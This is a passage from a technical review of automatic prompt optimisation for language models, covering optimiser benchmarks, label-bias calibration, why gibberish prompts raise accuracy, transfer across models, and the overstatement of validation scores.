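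The biggest gains came from correcting a bias towards one answer. Under the fixed prompt, Granite 4 Tiny rejected 99.8% of the queries it should reject but sent only 37.3% of valid ones to the right place. Solved examples raised its accuracy on valid queries to 94.9% but lowered its accuracy on those it should reject to 67.2%. The same kind of shift harmed Qwen3.5 2B, which already handled both kinds of query well.

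### Six optimisers on chess puzzles

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of these comparisons. It uses 559 puzzles to search for prompts and another 559 to test them. The model receives a position and a list of legal moves, and it solves a puzzle only if it finds every move of the solution. This task is harder than classification, and the searches change whole instructions and solved examples instead of adding a few tokens.

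All six optimisers, including GEPA, started from a one-sentence instruction. COPRO rewrites the instruction using only scores as feedback. BootstrapFewShot adds examples that the model has solved, and BootstrapRandomSearch tries random sets of them. MIPROv2 searches over combinations of instructions and examples. SIMBA compares successful and failed attempts, then adds an example or a written rule. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the new instructions for the optimisers that used them.

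The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Starting prompt | Best optimiser | Worst optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.8 | SIMBA, 5.9 | BootstrapRandomSearch and MIPROv2, 5.0 |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.3 | GEPA, 9.3 | COPRO, 7.7 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5 | GEPA, 10.4 | MIPROv2, 8.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6 | GEPA, 12.3 | MIPROv2, 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5 | GEPA, 16.3 | MIPROv2, 14.5 |
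| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3 | SIMBA, 33.9 | GEPA, 27.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7 | No improvement | BootstrapFewShot, 23.2 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.9 | SIMBA, 32.7 | BootstrapFewShot, 28.9 |

GEPA did best on four models but worst on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, where the gains were largest. On that model, BootstrapRandomSearch scored 33.2% and SIMBA scored 33.9%, a difference within the noise. Of the 47 pairings of a model with an optimiser, 25 raised the average score, 16 lowered it, and four returned the original prompt in every run. The pairings exclude SIMBA with Jev, since SIMBA cannot run on Jev, which picks a legal move instead of writing text. Fourteen of the gains were statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce two or three.

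Lesort and colleagues ran each optimiser with its recommended settings, so the budgets were unequal. GEPA could score about 3,400 attempts, while BootstrapRandomSearch compared 16 sets of examples and BootstrapFewShot made one pass to collect examples. The results are useful for choosing a tool to run with its recommended settings, but they don't show which algorithm makes the best use of a given number of queries.

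Optimisation also changed the models' ranking. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite started more than five points behind GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark and finished ahead of both. Counting only the variation between runs, it leads Luna by about 3.4 standard errors but Muse Spark by only 1.3. Each model's final score is the best of up to six measured on the test puzzles, which favours models whose results vary more.

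The optimised prompts were partly specific to their models. When Lesort and colleagues gave each prompt to the other models, scores rose in 31 of 49 pairings and fell in 16. The prompt that greatly helped Flash Lite lowered the scores of five of the seven other models. Better puzzle-solving also did not clearly lead to better play. In short games against the chess program Stockfish, optimised prompts produced no statistically significant improvement in the average quality of three models' moves.

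### Why search works on some tasks and not others

A search can improve a prompt only if its scores distinguish good prompts from bad ones. In *p1*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain when that is possible by splitting the variation in prompts' scores into signal and noise.

Suppose a search compares *N* prompts on one question and samples *M* answers with each. Prompt *n* has a true success rate of *pₙ*, and its measured rate is *r̂ₙ*. The expected variance of the measured rates is

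$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)\big] = \Big(1-\frac{1}{N}\Big)\,\frac{\overline{p\,(1-p)}}{M} \;+\; \overline{(p-\bar p)^2}$$

A bar marks an average over the *N* prompts. The first term is noise from the randomness of the answers, and it shrinks as *M* grows. The second term, the signal, is the real difference between prompts. For two prompts with success rates of 0.4 and 0.6 and one answer each, the noise term is 0.12 and the signal term is 0.01, so the better prompt will often lose. With 32 answers each, the noise term falls to 0.004, well below the signal term.

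More questions also reduce the noise, but they can reduce the signal. If one prompt helps with geometry and hurts with algebra, and another does the opposite, their average scores on a mixed set will be nearly the same. Gao and colleagues found this pattern on AIME, a mathematics competition. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, a prompt that helped with one request tended to help with others. Reinforcement learning and GEPA both improved Qwen3 4B by more than four points on IFBench, but neither had a measurable effect on AIME.

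Their remedy is to train on the very few questions where prompts differ most. With two problems from the 2024 competition, the search raised Qwen3 4B's accuracy on the 2025 competition from 47.0% to 54.0%. The result depended heavily on which problems were chosen. Another pair gave 50.1%, and one problem used alone lowered accuracy to 45.0%. On IFBench, where the full set already gave a clear signal, using fewer questions made the result worse.

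This analysis helps explain why token search worked on Flan-T5. Reading the probabilities of label words involves no random sampling, so the same prompt always gets the same score on the same examples, and the noise term disappears. The remaining risk is that the few labelled examples are unrepresentative.

### Does the prompt matter less for larger models?

The next table compares the gains in this and earlier sections. The last column shows each gain as a share of the errors the model made with the fixed prompt.

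| Test and search | Model | Fixed prompt | Searched prompt | Gain | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight classification tasks, evolutionary search of a pruned pool | Flan-T5 base | 66.6 | 72.7 | 6.1 | 18% |
| | Flan-T5 large | 80.7 | 84.2 | 3.5 | 18% |
| Nine classification tasks, best of 160 random strings | GPT-2 large | 50.5 | 62.3 | 11.8 | 24% |
| | Mistral 7B | 69.4 | 75.5 | 6.1 | 20% |
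| | Mistral 7B Instruct | 74.0 | 75.3 | 1.3 | 5% |
| IFBench, reinforcement learning | Qwen3 1.7B | 24.5 | 32.0 | 7.5 | 10% |
| | Qwen3 4B | 35.0 | 39.5 | 4.4 | 7% |
| AIME 2025, training on two problems | Qwen3 1.7B | 35.6 | 37.0 | 1.4 | 2% |
| | Qwen3 4B | 47.0 | 54.0 | 7.0 | 13% |

The larger model gained fewer points in every comparison except AIME, but much of that difference arises because it started with fewer errors. Search removed the same share of errors from both Flan-T5 models, and nearly the same share from GPT-2 large and Mistral 7B, which has about nine times as many parameters. Instruction training made a bigger difference than size in this table. Mistral 7B and its Instruct version are the same size, but random strings removed 20% of the errors from one and 5% from the other.

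Studies that measure how much scores vary across prompts, without searching for the best one, give mixed results on whether larger models vary less. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that, on a set of school science questions, variation falls steadily as models in the same series get larger. *Promptception* (2025), which tests models that also read images, found that a 1B model was highly sensitive to the prompt and that sensitivity differed little between 8B and 38B models. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites measurements in which the standard deviation across prompts rose slightly, from 0.133 for the 7B version of Llama 2 Chat to 0.156 for the 70B version. The 70B model scored 9.4% with its worst prompt and about 55% with its best.

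The same review concludes that instruction training raises average scores but leaves sensitivity largely intact, which seems to conflict with the Mistral result. Both can be true, because a few very bad prompts can produce a wide spread even when a sensible fixed prompt is already close to the best one. Much of the evidence also compares models that differ in more than one way. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) argues that isolating the effect of further training requires testing the same model before and after it.

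How badly the starting prompt suits a model seems to predict the gain from prompt search better than size does. In the routing study, the best alternative prompt added 28.8 points for the 7B Granite model and nothing for the 2B Qwen model. In Hazman and colleagues' experiments, the models that started lower gained more from the grammar-guided search, which added 13.3 points for the 3B model, 29.5 for the 8B model and none on average for the 9B model.

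### Can a better prompt make up for a smaller model?

A better prompt can bring a small model close to a larger one when the small model already has the necessary ability. Šléher and colleagues tested 22 models on query routing with a fixed prompt, and Gemma 3 27B scored highest, at 96.0. Qwen3.5 9B scored 95.7 when its prompt included solved examples, but it had trailed by only 1.5 points without them.

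Qwen3 8B still scored below larger models on grammar correction after its prompt was optimised. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) reports that a prompt optimised for Qwen3 8B raised its score from 50.7 to 52.3. With the same prompt, GPT-4.1 mini scored 54.9, Gemini 3 Flash scored 56.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 58.5. A prompt optimised for Gemini cut Qwen3 8B's score to 23.6.

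The gap was widest in chess. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the model that wrote prompts for the others, solved 55.4% of the puzzles with the one-sentence instruction. The highest score among the eight other models, with any of the six optimisers, was 33.9%.

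## Why can a meaningless string raise accuracy?

The string "cruise perfect properly review cruise" contains no information about the film review that follows it, yet it raised Flan-T5 base's accuracy by five points. There are four main explanations. The string may correct a bias towards one of the label words, signal the task or the form of the answer, supply words from the task's subject area, or exploit a quirk of one model. More than one can be true. On classification tasks, bias correction has the most direct evidence and could account for most of the gain on some of them.

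### Higher accuracy from the same information

Let a review's score be the logarithm of the probability of "positive" minus the logarithm of the probability of "negative". The model answers "positive" when the score is above zero. Suppose the scores average 3 on positive reviews and 1 on negative ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class, and half the reviews are positive. The model then leans heavily towards "positive", since even negative reviews usually score above zero. If Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations above its mean, the accuracy is

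$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Phi(3) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Phi(-1) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.999) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.159) \approx 0.58$$

Now suppose that a string placed in front of every review lowers every score by 2. The averages become 1 and −1, and the accuracy becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Phi(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Phi(1) \approx 0.84$$

| | Without the string | With the string |
|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews answered correctly | 99.9% | 84.1% |
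| Negative reviews answered correctly | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| Accuracy | 57.9% | 84.1% |
| Chance that a random positive review outscores a random negative one | 92.1% | 92.1% |

The last row, the AUC, measures how well the scores separate the two classes regardless of the threshold. It stays the same because the string moves every score by the same amount. An experimenter could get the same 84% by leaving the slot empty and accepting "positive" only when the score exceeds 2, a probability above 88%. To exceed 84%, a string would have to move the two averages further apart or reduce the spread. With averages of 1.5 and −1.5, for example, accuracy would be 93%.

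*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found a real case of this in GPT-3. With one prompt for SST-2, the model gave "positive" a high probability far too often. With the same prompt, raising the threshold for "positive" from 0.5 to 0.68 would have given 94% accuracy on the validation set. That threshold was the best for those examples, so the 94% is slightly optimistic.

### Where the bias comes from

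Zhao and colleagues traced the bias to GPT-3's tendency to output answers that are frequent among the solved examples in its input, answers that appear near the end of the input, and words that are common in its training data. Reversing the order of two solved examples cut the 2.7-billion-parameter version's accuracy on SST-2 from 88.5% to 51.3%. On DBPedia, a task with 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 predicted "book" eleven times as often as "artist".

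The prompts that Zhou and colleagues searched for on Flan-T5 contain no solved examples, so the first of these biases cannot affect them. The template's wording and the model's preference for common words still can. Later work has identified further biases. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, describes one that depends on the number of tokens in a label.

If the problem is a shift in the scores, measuring the shift should be enough to remove it. Contextual calibration, which Zhao and colleagues propose, does this without labelled examples. It replaces the review with a string with no content, such as "N/A", and records the probability the model gives each label word. In one case GPT-3 gave "positive" 0.618 and "negative" 0.382, when a neutral answer would have been 0.5 for each. The method then divides each label word's probability for a real review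 by its probability for "N/A". A review with a probability of 0.60 for "positive" gets 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for "positive" and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for "negative", so the answer changes to "negative".

With no solved examples in the input, this correction raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 43.9% to 73.9% on AG News and from 22.0% to 59.7% on DBPedia. On RTE, accuracy stayed at 57.8%. Using the gibberish string "dasjhasjkdhjskdhds" as the neutral input to measure the bias raised accuracy on SST-2 from 66.5% to 79.3%, slightly more than the standard set of neutral inputs did.

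Another method, batch calibration, estimates the bias from the model's average prediction over a batch of unlabelled examples, as *TriCalRAG* (2026) explains. It needs no neutral input, but if the batch really does contain more of one class, the estimate can include that imbalance as if it were model bias.

Newer models still have the problem, and calibration often doesn't fix it. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) examined 45 cases, across five models, in which the answers had collapsed onto one label. Contextual calibration repaired 16 of them, including 6 of 12 on Llama 3 and 4 of 7 on Qwen3.5. In the other cases, the neutral inputs may have given a poor estimate of the bias, or the scores may have contained too little information about the right answer for any threshold to help.

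### How much of a searched prompt's gain could be calibration?

Shi, Han and colleagues (*Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning*, 2022) tested whether searched prompts work by evening out the probabilities a model gives to the label words. They used gradients to find many prompts for GPT-2 large, then put a neutral sentence such as "This is a movie review" after each prompt and measured how evenly the model divided its probability among the label words. Prompts that produced a more even split tended to be more accurate. The rank correlation between evenness and accuracy was 0.61 on SST-2, 0.75 on Amazon product reviews and 0.43 on AG News.

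A correlation can't show that the balance caused the accuracy, but Shi and colleagues also report results for an empty slot with PMI calibration. PMI divides each label word's probability by its probability after a neutral phrase, much as contextual calibration does. The table compares the calibrated empty slot with five-token prompts from their searches. The last column is the gain from calibration divided by the gain from the gibberish prompt.

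| Task | Empty slot | Empty slot, calibrated without labels | Gibberish prompt | Best readable prompt | Calibration's gain as a share of the gibberish prompt's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 66.5 | 85.6 | 87.6 | 87.5 | 91% |
| Amazon | 75.8 | 76.2 | 82.2 | 83.1 | 6% |
| AG News | 49.7 | 64.1 | 69.3 | 71.1 | 73% |

On SST-2, a correction that used no labels and no search gave nine tenths of the gain from the gibberish prompt. But it gave almost no gain on Amazon reviews, which use the same label words. The prompt may have helped GPT-2 tell good Amazon reviews from bad ones. Or the neutral phrase used in the correction may have set the wrong threshold, and a better threshold might have done as well as the prompt. We can't tell from these figures which explanation is right.

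Shi and colleagues then searched for prompts without using any labels. They scored prompts higher if they balanced the model's answers over a set of unlabelled examples and made the examples themselves more probable as text. The ten-token prompts found this way averaged 88.2% on SST-2, 85.3% on Amazon and 68.0% on AG News, compared with 88.9%, 86.4% and 76.4% for ten-token prompts found with labels. Labels added only about a point on the two sentiment tasks, but more than eight on AG News, where the model has to choose among four topics.

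### Does the string signal the task or the answer format?

A string might also help the model recognise its task. Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested this in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, using more than 30 hand-written templates for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Some described the task properly, some described a different task, and some contained only the two sentences. Others added an irrelevant sentence, such as a warning that boiling bonito flakes for too long makes the stock too strong.

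After training on a small number of examples, models did about as well with irrelevant templates as with proper instructions. They usually did much worse with no added text. Text between the two input sentences evidently helped, even when it had nothing to do with the task.

The label words mattered more than the template. With 32 training examples and the same template, the model ALBERT's median accuracy was 22.2 percentage points higher when "yes" meant that one sentence followed from another than when "no" meant this. Models given an irrelevant template and the labels "yes" and "no" often learned faster than models given a proper instruction and the labels "cat" and "dog".

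T0++, a model trained on many instructions, scored 78% on RTE without any training examples when the template asked whether the text was grammatically correct, the same as with a proper instruction. All the sentences in RTE are grammatical, so a model that answered the question as written would have scored 52.7%. But across all its templates, T0++ did significantly better with proper instructions than with any other kind, so the meaning of the template had some effect.

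Wang, Hu and Bing (2025), in *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, studied prompts that started as ordinary text and became gibberish. Their evolutionary search begins with copies of a prompt containing solved examples. Each mutation deletes one to four tokens without adding or reordering any, and the search keeps the shortened prompts that score well.

On six classification tasks, this raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's average accuracy from 69.6% to 77.5% with one-shot prompts, while deleting about half of the text. With four-shot prompts, accuracy rose from 72.0% to 81.3%. A simpler deletion search removed five words from an instruction for arithmetic problems, leaving "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer", and raised accuracy from 81.5% to 86.7%.

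Wang and colleagues then removed more parts of the shortened prompts to see which mattered. Most of the prompts still had some label words, and deleting these lowered accuracy slightly on average. Deleting the whole answer part of each example, including cues such as "Sentiment:", lowered it much more. This supports the idea that a broken prompt can still work because it shows where the answer goes and what it looks like. But some SNLI prompts improved without their answer parts. Solved examples also bias a model towards certain labels, so deleting tokens may have changed that bias too.

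The results were stranger when random words replaced the label words. Accuracy was close to guessing without deletions, but after deletions, some prompts for a 70B model did almost as well as prompts with sensible label words. Wang and colleagues do not establish why.

Format also matters when a model writes out its answer, because a scoring program may fail to find a correct answer in the text. Batorski and colleagues made gibberish prompts that kept just enough English to specify the form of the final answer. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Qwen3.5 27B averaged 55.2% with these prompts and 41.1% with the best of seven standard general-purpose prompts. On three smaller models, the gibberish prompts scored from 10.7 points below the best standard prompt to 1.1 points above it.

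The 27B model also scored only 47% to 83% on GSM8K with the standard prompts but 92% with readable, irrelevant ones, so many of its errors under the standard prompts probably had little to do with mathematics. The searches on Flan-T5 and GPT-2 could not have raised accuracy by fixing unreadable answers, because those models never write an answer in the experiments.

Searches that rewrite whole instructions may work largely through format too. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet improve its instructions after reading its own answers alongside the correct ones. In some runs they replaced the correct answers with wrong ones, which caused no significant drop in accuracy on any of three tests. They think the improved instructions mostly gave general advice that doesn't depend on the right answer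 to a particular question, such as to reason step by step or not to conclude "unknown".

A token search still needs labels, because greedy, evolutionary and swarm search use them to choose among prompts. The wrong answers that Melcer and colleagues supplied affected how the model wrote new instructions. When they also used wrong answers to choose among the instructions, accuracy fell on an arithmetic test, although this was an exploratory result from five runs per condition.

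### Do the words have to fit the subject?

Several of the searched prompts contain words related to the task. The SST-2 string includes "review", and Shi and colleagues found that "mascara" followed by two line breaks worked well for product reviews. They asked GPT-3 to continue the ten best prompts for each task and ten random sentences, then counted the task-related words in the prompts and continuations. On SST-2, the average was 23.4 for the searched prompts and 1.3 for the random sentences. The searched prompts also had higher accuracy, 89.4% compared with 67.2%. But the search had selected them for accuracy, so the comparison cannot show how much the film-related words contributed.

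Gibberish itself does not seem to be an advantage. When Shi and colleagues added a mild preference for fluent text to their search, the average accuracy of ten-token prompts rose on all three tasks. The difference was largest on Amazon reviews, where prompts averaged 86.4% with the preference and 75.3% without it, slightly below the accuracy with the prompt slot left empty. A search without this preference can still return gibberish because there are far more meaningless strings than meaningful ones.

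Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, tested which tokens in such strings affect the output. They searched for ten-token prompts that made the open model Pythia 6.9B write a chosen continuation, then tried deleting or replacing each token. They could shorten 73% of the prompts without changing the continuation. Some of the remaining tokens were fillers that many unrelated tokens could replace. Others were keywords with few substitutes, usually related in meaning, such as "Iran" for "Tehran".

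The last token had by far the most influence, and it usually linked naturally to the text that followed. This may help explain the effect of the random strings that Lu and colleagues placed directly before the answer. It is less relevant to the Flan-T5 searches, which put their five tokens at the start of the input. The last-token finding also comes from experiments that measured exact continuations, and a string can change a classification without controlling whole sentences.

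For readable instructions, the wording that helps depends on the task. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, analysed 2,095 pairs of consecutive prompts from real optimisation runs. They adjusted for differences such as the length of the earlier prompt and asked which kinds of edits went with higher or lower accuracy. Four associations remained significant after correction for the number of tests:

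| Edit | Type of task | Associated change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| More encouragement to monitor one's own reasoning | Sequential | +6.2 |
| More redundant or irrelevant information | Sequential | −6.0 |
| Adding directives such as "make sure to" | Mathematics | −10.3 |
| Adding demands for brevity or simplicity | Logic | −8.3 |

These associations may not be causal, since an optimiser often changes several things at once and may add directives because a prompt is already doing badly. The mathematics result comes mostly from one dataset. The study somewhat supports the idea that instructions work through their content, but it did not examine gibberish or label bias.

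### Is it a quirk of one model?

If a string worked only because of an accident in one model's training, it should fail on others. Batorski and colleagues tested two smaller models with irrelevant prompts that a search had found for OLMo 3 7B. They conclude that the prompts transfer poorly, but the scores are low partly because the smaller models are weaker. A fairer comparison is with each smaller model's scores on prompts that the same search found for it.

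| Benchmark | Model | Prompt found for OLMo 3 | Prompt found for this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3.5 0.8B | 37.8 | 53.2 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.2 1B | 36.5 | 38.7 |
| MATH500 | Qwen3.5 0.8B | 23.7 | 24.7 |
| MATH500 | Llama 3.2 1B | 15.3 | 20.7 |
| MedQA | Qwen3.5 0.8B | 38.0 | 40.2 |
| MedQA | Llama 3.2 1B | 38.4 | 40.4 |

The borrowed prompt did worse every time, but only once by more than about five points. The search had gained little over ordinary prompts for these small models, so there was little gain to lose. Moving a prompt to a different kind of task lowered accuracy far more, as when OLMo 3 scored low on GSM8K with a medical prompt.

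Bias correction can also look like a quirk, because a string that corrects the bias in one setting may not do so in another. Zhao and colleagues found that the bias depends on the whole input, including the template and any solved examples, so a string that lowers the score for "positive" by the right amount in one setting may lower it too much or too little elsewhere. That could explain why random strings chosen for one task did badly on others, and why changing the template in *Evolving Prompts In-Context* moved the accuracy of its shortened prompts on SNLI by up to 14.3 points.

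Why ungrammatical machine-made prompts work better than human-written ones remains unexplained. *Unnatural language processing* (2023) compared how models process the two kinds internally and found marked differences at every stage, but it does not explain the higher accuracy.

### Was the ability already there?

In the example at the start of this section, the same model scores 58% or 84% depending on five tokens. On one view, the model already had the ability and the first test measured it badly, since the model's scores separated the reviews equally well in both cases. On another view, the system had to learn where to put the threshold from the labelled examples. Without those labels, the model would have kept calling most negative reviews "positive".

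A five-token prompt can carry only a little information from the labels. A pool of 200 tokens allows 3.2 × 10¹¹ such prompts, so choosing one conveys at most log₂(3.2 × 10¹¹) ≈ 38 bits, about as much as five letters of stored text. The pruned pool carries some further information from the labels, but far too little to describe how film critics express approval. The model must have learned that in training. Setting a threshold takes very little information, since seven bits are enough to choose among 128 settings.

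Both views can therefore be right about different parts of the result, because the model's training supplies the ability to separate the classes and the labels may supply the threshold. Anyone who says that a model can classify reviews with 84% accuracy should say whether this includes a threshold set with labelled data. AUC better measures how well the scores separate the classes, while accuracy with the original prompt better measures what a user without labels will get.

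GPT-2 large reached 85.6% on SST-2 with calibration that used no labels, which weakens the view that a string raises accuracy by teaching the model the task. However, the method assumes that a neutral input should get balanced answers. MRPC's classes are uneven, so balanced answers may not give the highest accuracy there.

Webson and Pavlick point out that a model can fail because it lacks competence at the task or because it doesn't comply with the instruction. T0++ did well on RTE while apparently ignoring a question about grammar. This is evidence that it could judge whether one sentence followed from another, but not that it was following the instruction. Likewise, when a string found by search raises accuracy, that is weak evidence that the model understands the string.

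### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The missing comparison is between a searched prompt and a fixed prompt whose threshold is fitted to the labelled examples used in the search. Label-free calibration isn't a sufficient control because it can miss the best threshold, as it may have done on Amazon reviews. A full test would measure the accuracy of both prompts at the usual threshold of zero and at a fitted threshold. The table shows the results this test would give in three versions of the worked example.

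| What the searched string does to the average scores of 3 and 1 | Fixed prompt | Fixed prompt, fitted threshold | Searched prompt | Searched prompt, fitted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts them to 1 and −1 | 58% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Shifts and separates them, to 1.5 and −1.5 | 58% | 84% | 93% | 93% |
| Separates them but leaves the bias, at 4 and 1 | 58% | 84% | 58% | 93% |

In the first case, the search has found only a threshold. In the second, it has also improved the information in the scores. The third string improves the information just as much, but an ordinary search would miss it because its accuracy is no higher than the fixed prompt's. Adding calibration to the search would find such strings.

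With more than two classes, one threshold is not enough. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) fits a shift *b* and a slope *w* for each class, so that a raw score *m* becomes *b* + *wm*. With labelled data, this is ordinary logistic regression on the model's scores. For two classes, a positive slope only moves the threshold, because *b* + *ws* is above zero exactly when *s* is above −*b*/*w*. A negative slope would reverse the answers, which could correct a model that had the two label words swapped.

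Fitting a threshold would take few labels. With 16 examples per class, as in the Flan-T5 experiments, the midpoint between the two average scores has a standard error of about 0.18. An error of that size would lower accuracy in the worked example from 84.1% to 83.7%. Fitting the threshold would also take only one query, because a single pass over the labelled examples gives all the scores. The evolutionary search used thousands of queries.

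Existing studies cover parts of this experiment. Zhao and colleagues used labelled data to find the best scaling for each class on AG News and found that it did little better than calibration without labels, but they did not compare it with a searched prompt. Shi and colleagues used both searched prompts and label-free calibration, but did not include a fixed prompt calibrated with labels in their comparison. On Flan-T5, the experiment would need only the label-word probabilities that the searches already compute.

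## Does the gain survive on new data?

A prompt search picks the prompt that scores best on a few dozen labelled examples, and some of that success is luck. The chosen prompt's score on those examples is therefore too high on average, and the error grows as the number of examples shrinks. On separate test data, the gain is usually smaller but often still positive.

### The best of 100 equal prompts

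Suppose a search tries 100 prompts that all have a true accuracy of 80%, and keeps the one that scores highest on 32 validation examples. Each score has a standard error of about 7 points. If the prompts' errors are independent, the highest score will average 95.5%, and there is a 96% chance that at least one prompt will get 30 or more of the 32 examples right. On new examples, the chosen prompt's expected accuracy is still 80%.

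In practice the errors in the prompts' scores are correlated, because an easy set of examples helps every prompt. If this shared luck accounts for half the variance in the scores, the inflation falls from about 15 points to about 11, and the winning prompt still appears to score above 90%. Ranking prompts by log probability, as the Flan-T5 searches do, doesn't remove the effect of luck.

### What a separate test set can and cannot fix

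The luck that helped the winning prompt on the 32 validation examples doesn't carry over to new examples. If the experimenter tests only the winner on a separate test set, its score there will match its true accuracy on average. Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy on separate test data, so luck on the validation set can't explain the 6 to 8 points that searches of the pruned pool gained on Flan-T5 base.

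A test set cannot make up for a poor choice, however. Suppose the true accuracies of the 100 prompts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of *s* = 3 points, and the validation scores have independent errors with a standard error of *e*. As Hu and Tang show in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), the winner's average true advantage over a typical prompt is then

$$2.5 \times \frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}$$

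where 2.5 is the number of standard deviations by which the best of 100 draws exceeds the mean, on average.

| Validation examples | Standard error of one score | True advantage of the chosen prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 7.1 | 2.9 |
| 128 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| 512 | 1.8 | 6.5 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 7.5 |

With 32 examples, the search gets 2.9 of the 7.5 points available and has about a 15% chance of picking a prompt worse than the average one in the pool. A test set would reveal a bad pick, but an experimenter who then switches prompts because of the test score is using the test set as a second validation set.

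### Inflation in real searches

Hu and Tang had Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model read some of its mistakes and wrote four new versions. A program scored these on a small selection set and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. With 16 selection examples, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on the selection set than on 600 held-out examples. With 256 examples, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

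Only 4% to 39% of the rewrites after the first round were real improvements, which makes the bias worse. Suppose the standard error is 5 points and a rewrite is truly 5 points worse than the current instruction. It will still look better about 16% of the time, and the log will then show an average gain of 2.6 points instead of a 5-point loss.

Two widely used optimisers showed the same bias. With 16 validation examples, validation scores overstated the gain by up to 26 points for GEPA and up to 7 points for MIPROv2.

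Correcting the reported score is easier than choosing better instructions. Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions on 64 examples that the search never used for selection. This removed the bias on average, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. Over whole runs, stricter rules for accepting a change did no better than keeping any change that raised the score. Larger selection sets led to larger held-out gains on TREC but not on GSM8K.

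Chen found even wider gaps with propose-and-select. On IFBench, the best prompt for GPT-4.1 mini scored 96.7% on validation and 51.5% on the test. Chen attributes such gaps to selecting prompts on small validation sets, but selection can explain only part of this 45-point gap. The search compared 20 prompts on 30 examples. If all 20 had a true accuracy of 51.5%, the best would score only about 17 points too high on validation. The rest of the gap suggests that the validation requests were easier than the test requests.

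Results on AIME, the mathematics competition, show how much the choice of validation examples can matter. When Chen used the first 15 of 45 validation problems to choose a prompt for Qwen3 8B, the chosen prompt scored 73.3% on validation and 46.0% on the test. With a random 15, the scores were 66.7% and 55.3%, and with all 45 they were 55.6% and 53.3%. On LiveBench-Math, a set of mathematics problems, searching with three times as many rollouts raised validation accuracy but lowered held-out accuracy. These are single runs, so the size of each difference is uncertain.

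### Correcting a maximum without new data

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, correct for the same bias in a different setting. They ask how well a system could do if it sent every question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. They collected ten answers per question from each of 21 models on 16 benchmarks. Simply taking the model with the best record on each question favours models that were lucky on it. For *L* equally good models and *G* answers from each, the resulting bias is approximately

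$$\text{bias} \approx \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln L}{G}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the score of a single answer. The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates and shrinks faster with the amount of data. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 increases it by 41%, while collecting four times as many answers halves it. The approximation is too high when there are few candidates. For 100, it gives 3.0 standard errors instead of 2.5.

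Fowler and colleagues correct the best-model score in two ways. The first computes the score with different numbers of answers per question, fits a curve to its decline as that number rises, and extrapolates to an unlimited number. The second fits a statistical model of each question's difficulty and topic and each language model's aptitude for that topic, then takes the maximum of the fitted probabilities. Correction lowered the average score only from 89.4% to 88.8%, but it lowered the score on BigCodeBench, a programming test, from 53.6% to 49.1%. In simulations, the curve took its predicted shape only after about 50 answers per question, so extrapolating from ten is uncertain.

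Researchers could adapt the extrapolation to prompt search by varying the number of validation examples. Repeating the same examples would not help with Flan-T5, which always gives the same probabilities for the same input. But a corrected maximum estimates the accuracy of the best prompt in the pool, which may not be the prompt the search chose. In the example with 32 validation examples, the best prompt was 7.5 points better than average and the chosen one only 2.9. Someone who plans to use the chosen prompt needs to know its own gain, which a fresh test set measures directly.

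### Few-shot results that rely on hidden validation data

In few-shot learning, a model does a task after seeing only a few labelled examples. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) argued in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* that earlier work had greatly overestimated this ability, because experimenters had used many more labelled examples to choose the prompts and settings. One of their examples is CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images to text. Its accuracy on the ImageNet image collection is called "zero-shot", but its developers had tuned the prompts on ImageNet's training set of 1.28 million labelled images.

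Perez and colleagues tested prompt selection without the extra data. Nine models, from 82 million to 175 billion parameters, completed 41 kinds of factual statement, such as where a person was born. For each kind, the researchers chose from about 12 candidate prompts using just five labelled examples. For each example in turn, they gave the model the other four as solved examples and measured the probability it assigned to the right answer. They picked the prompt with the best average result.

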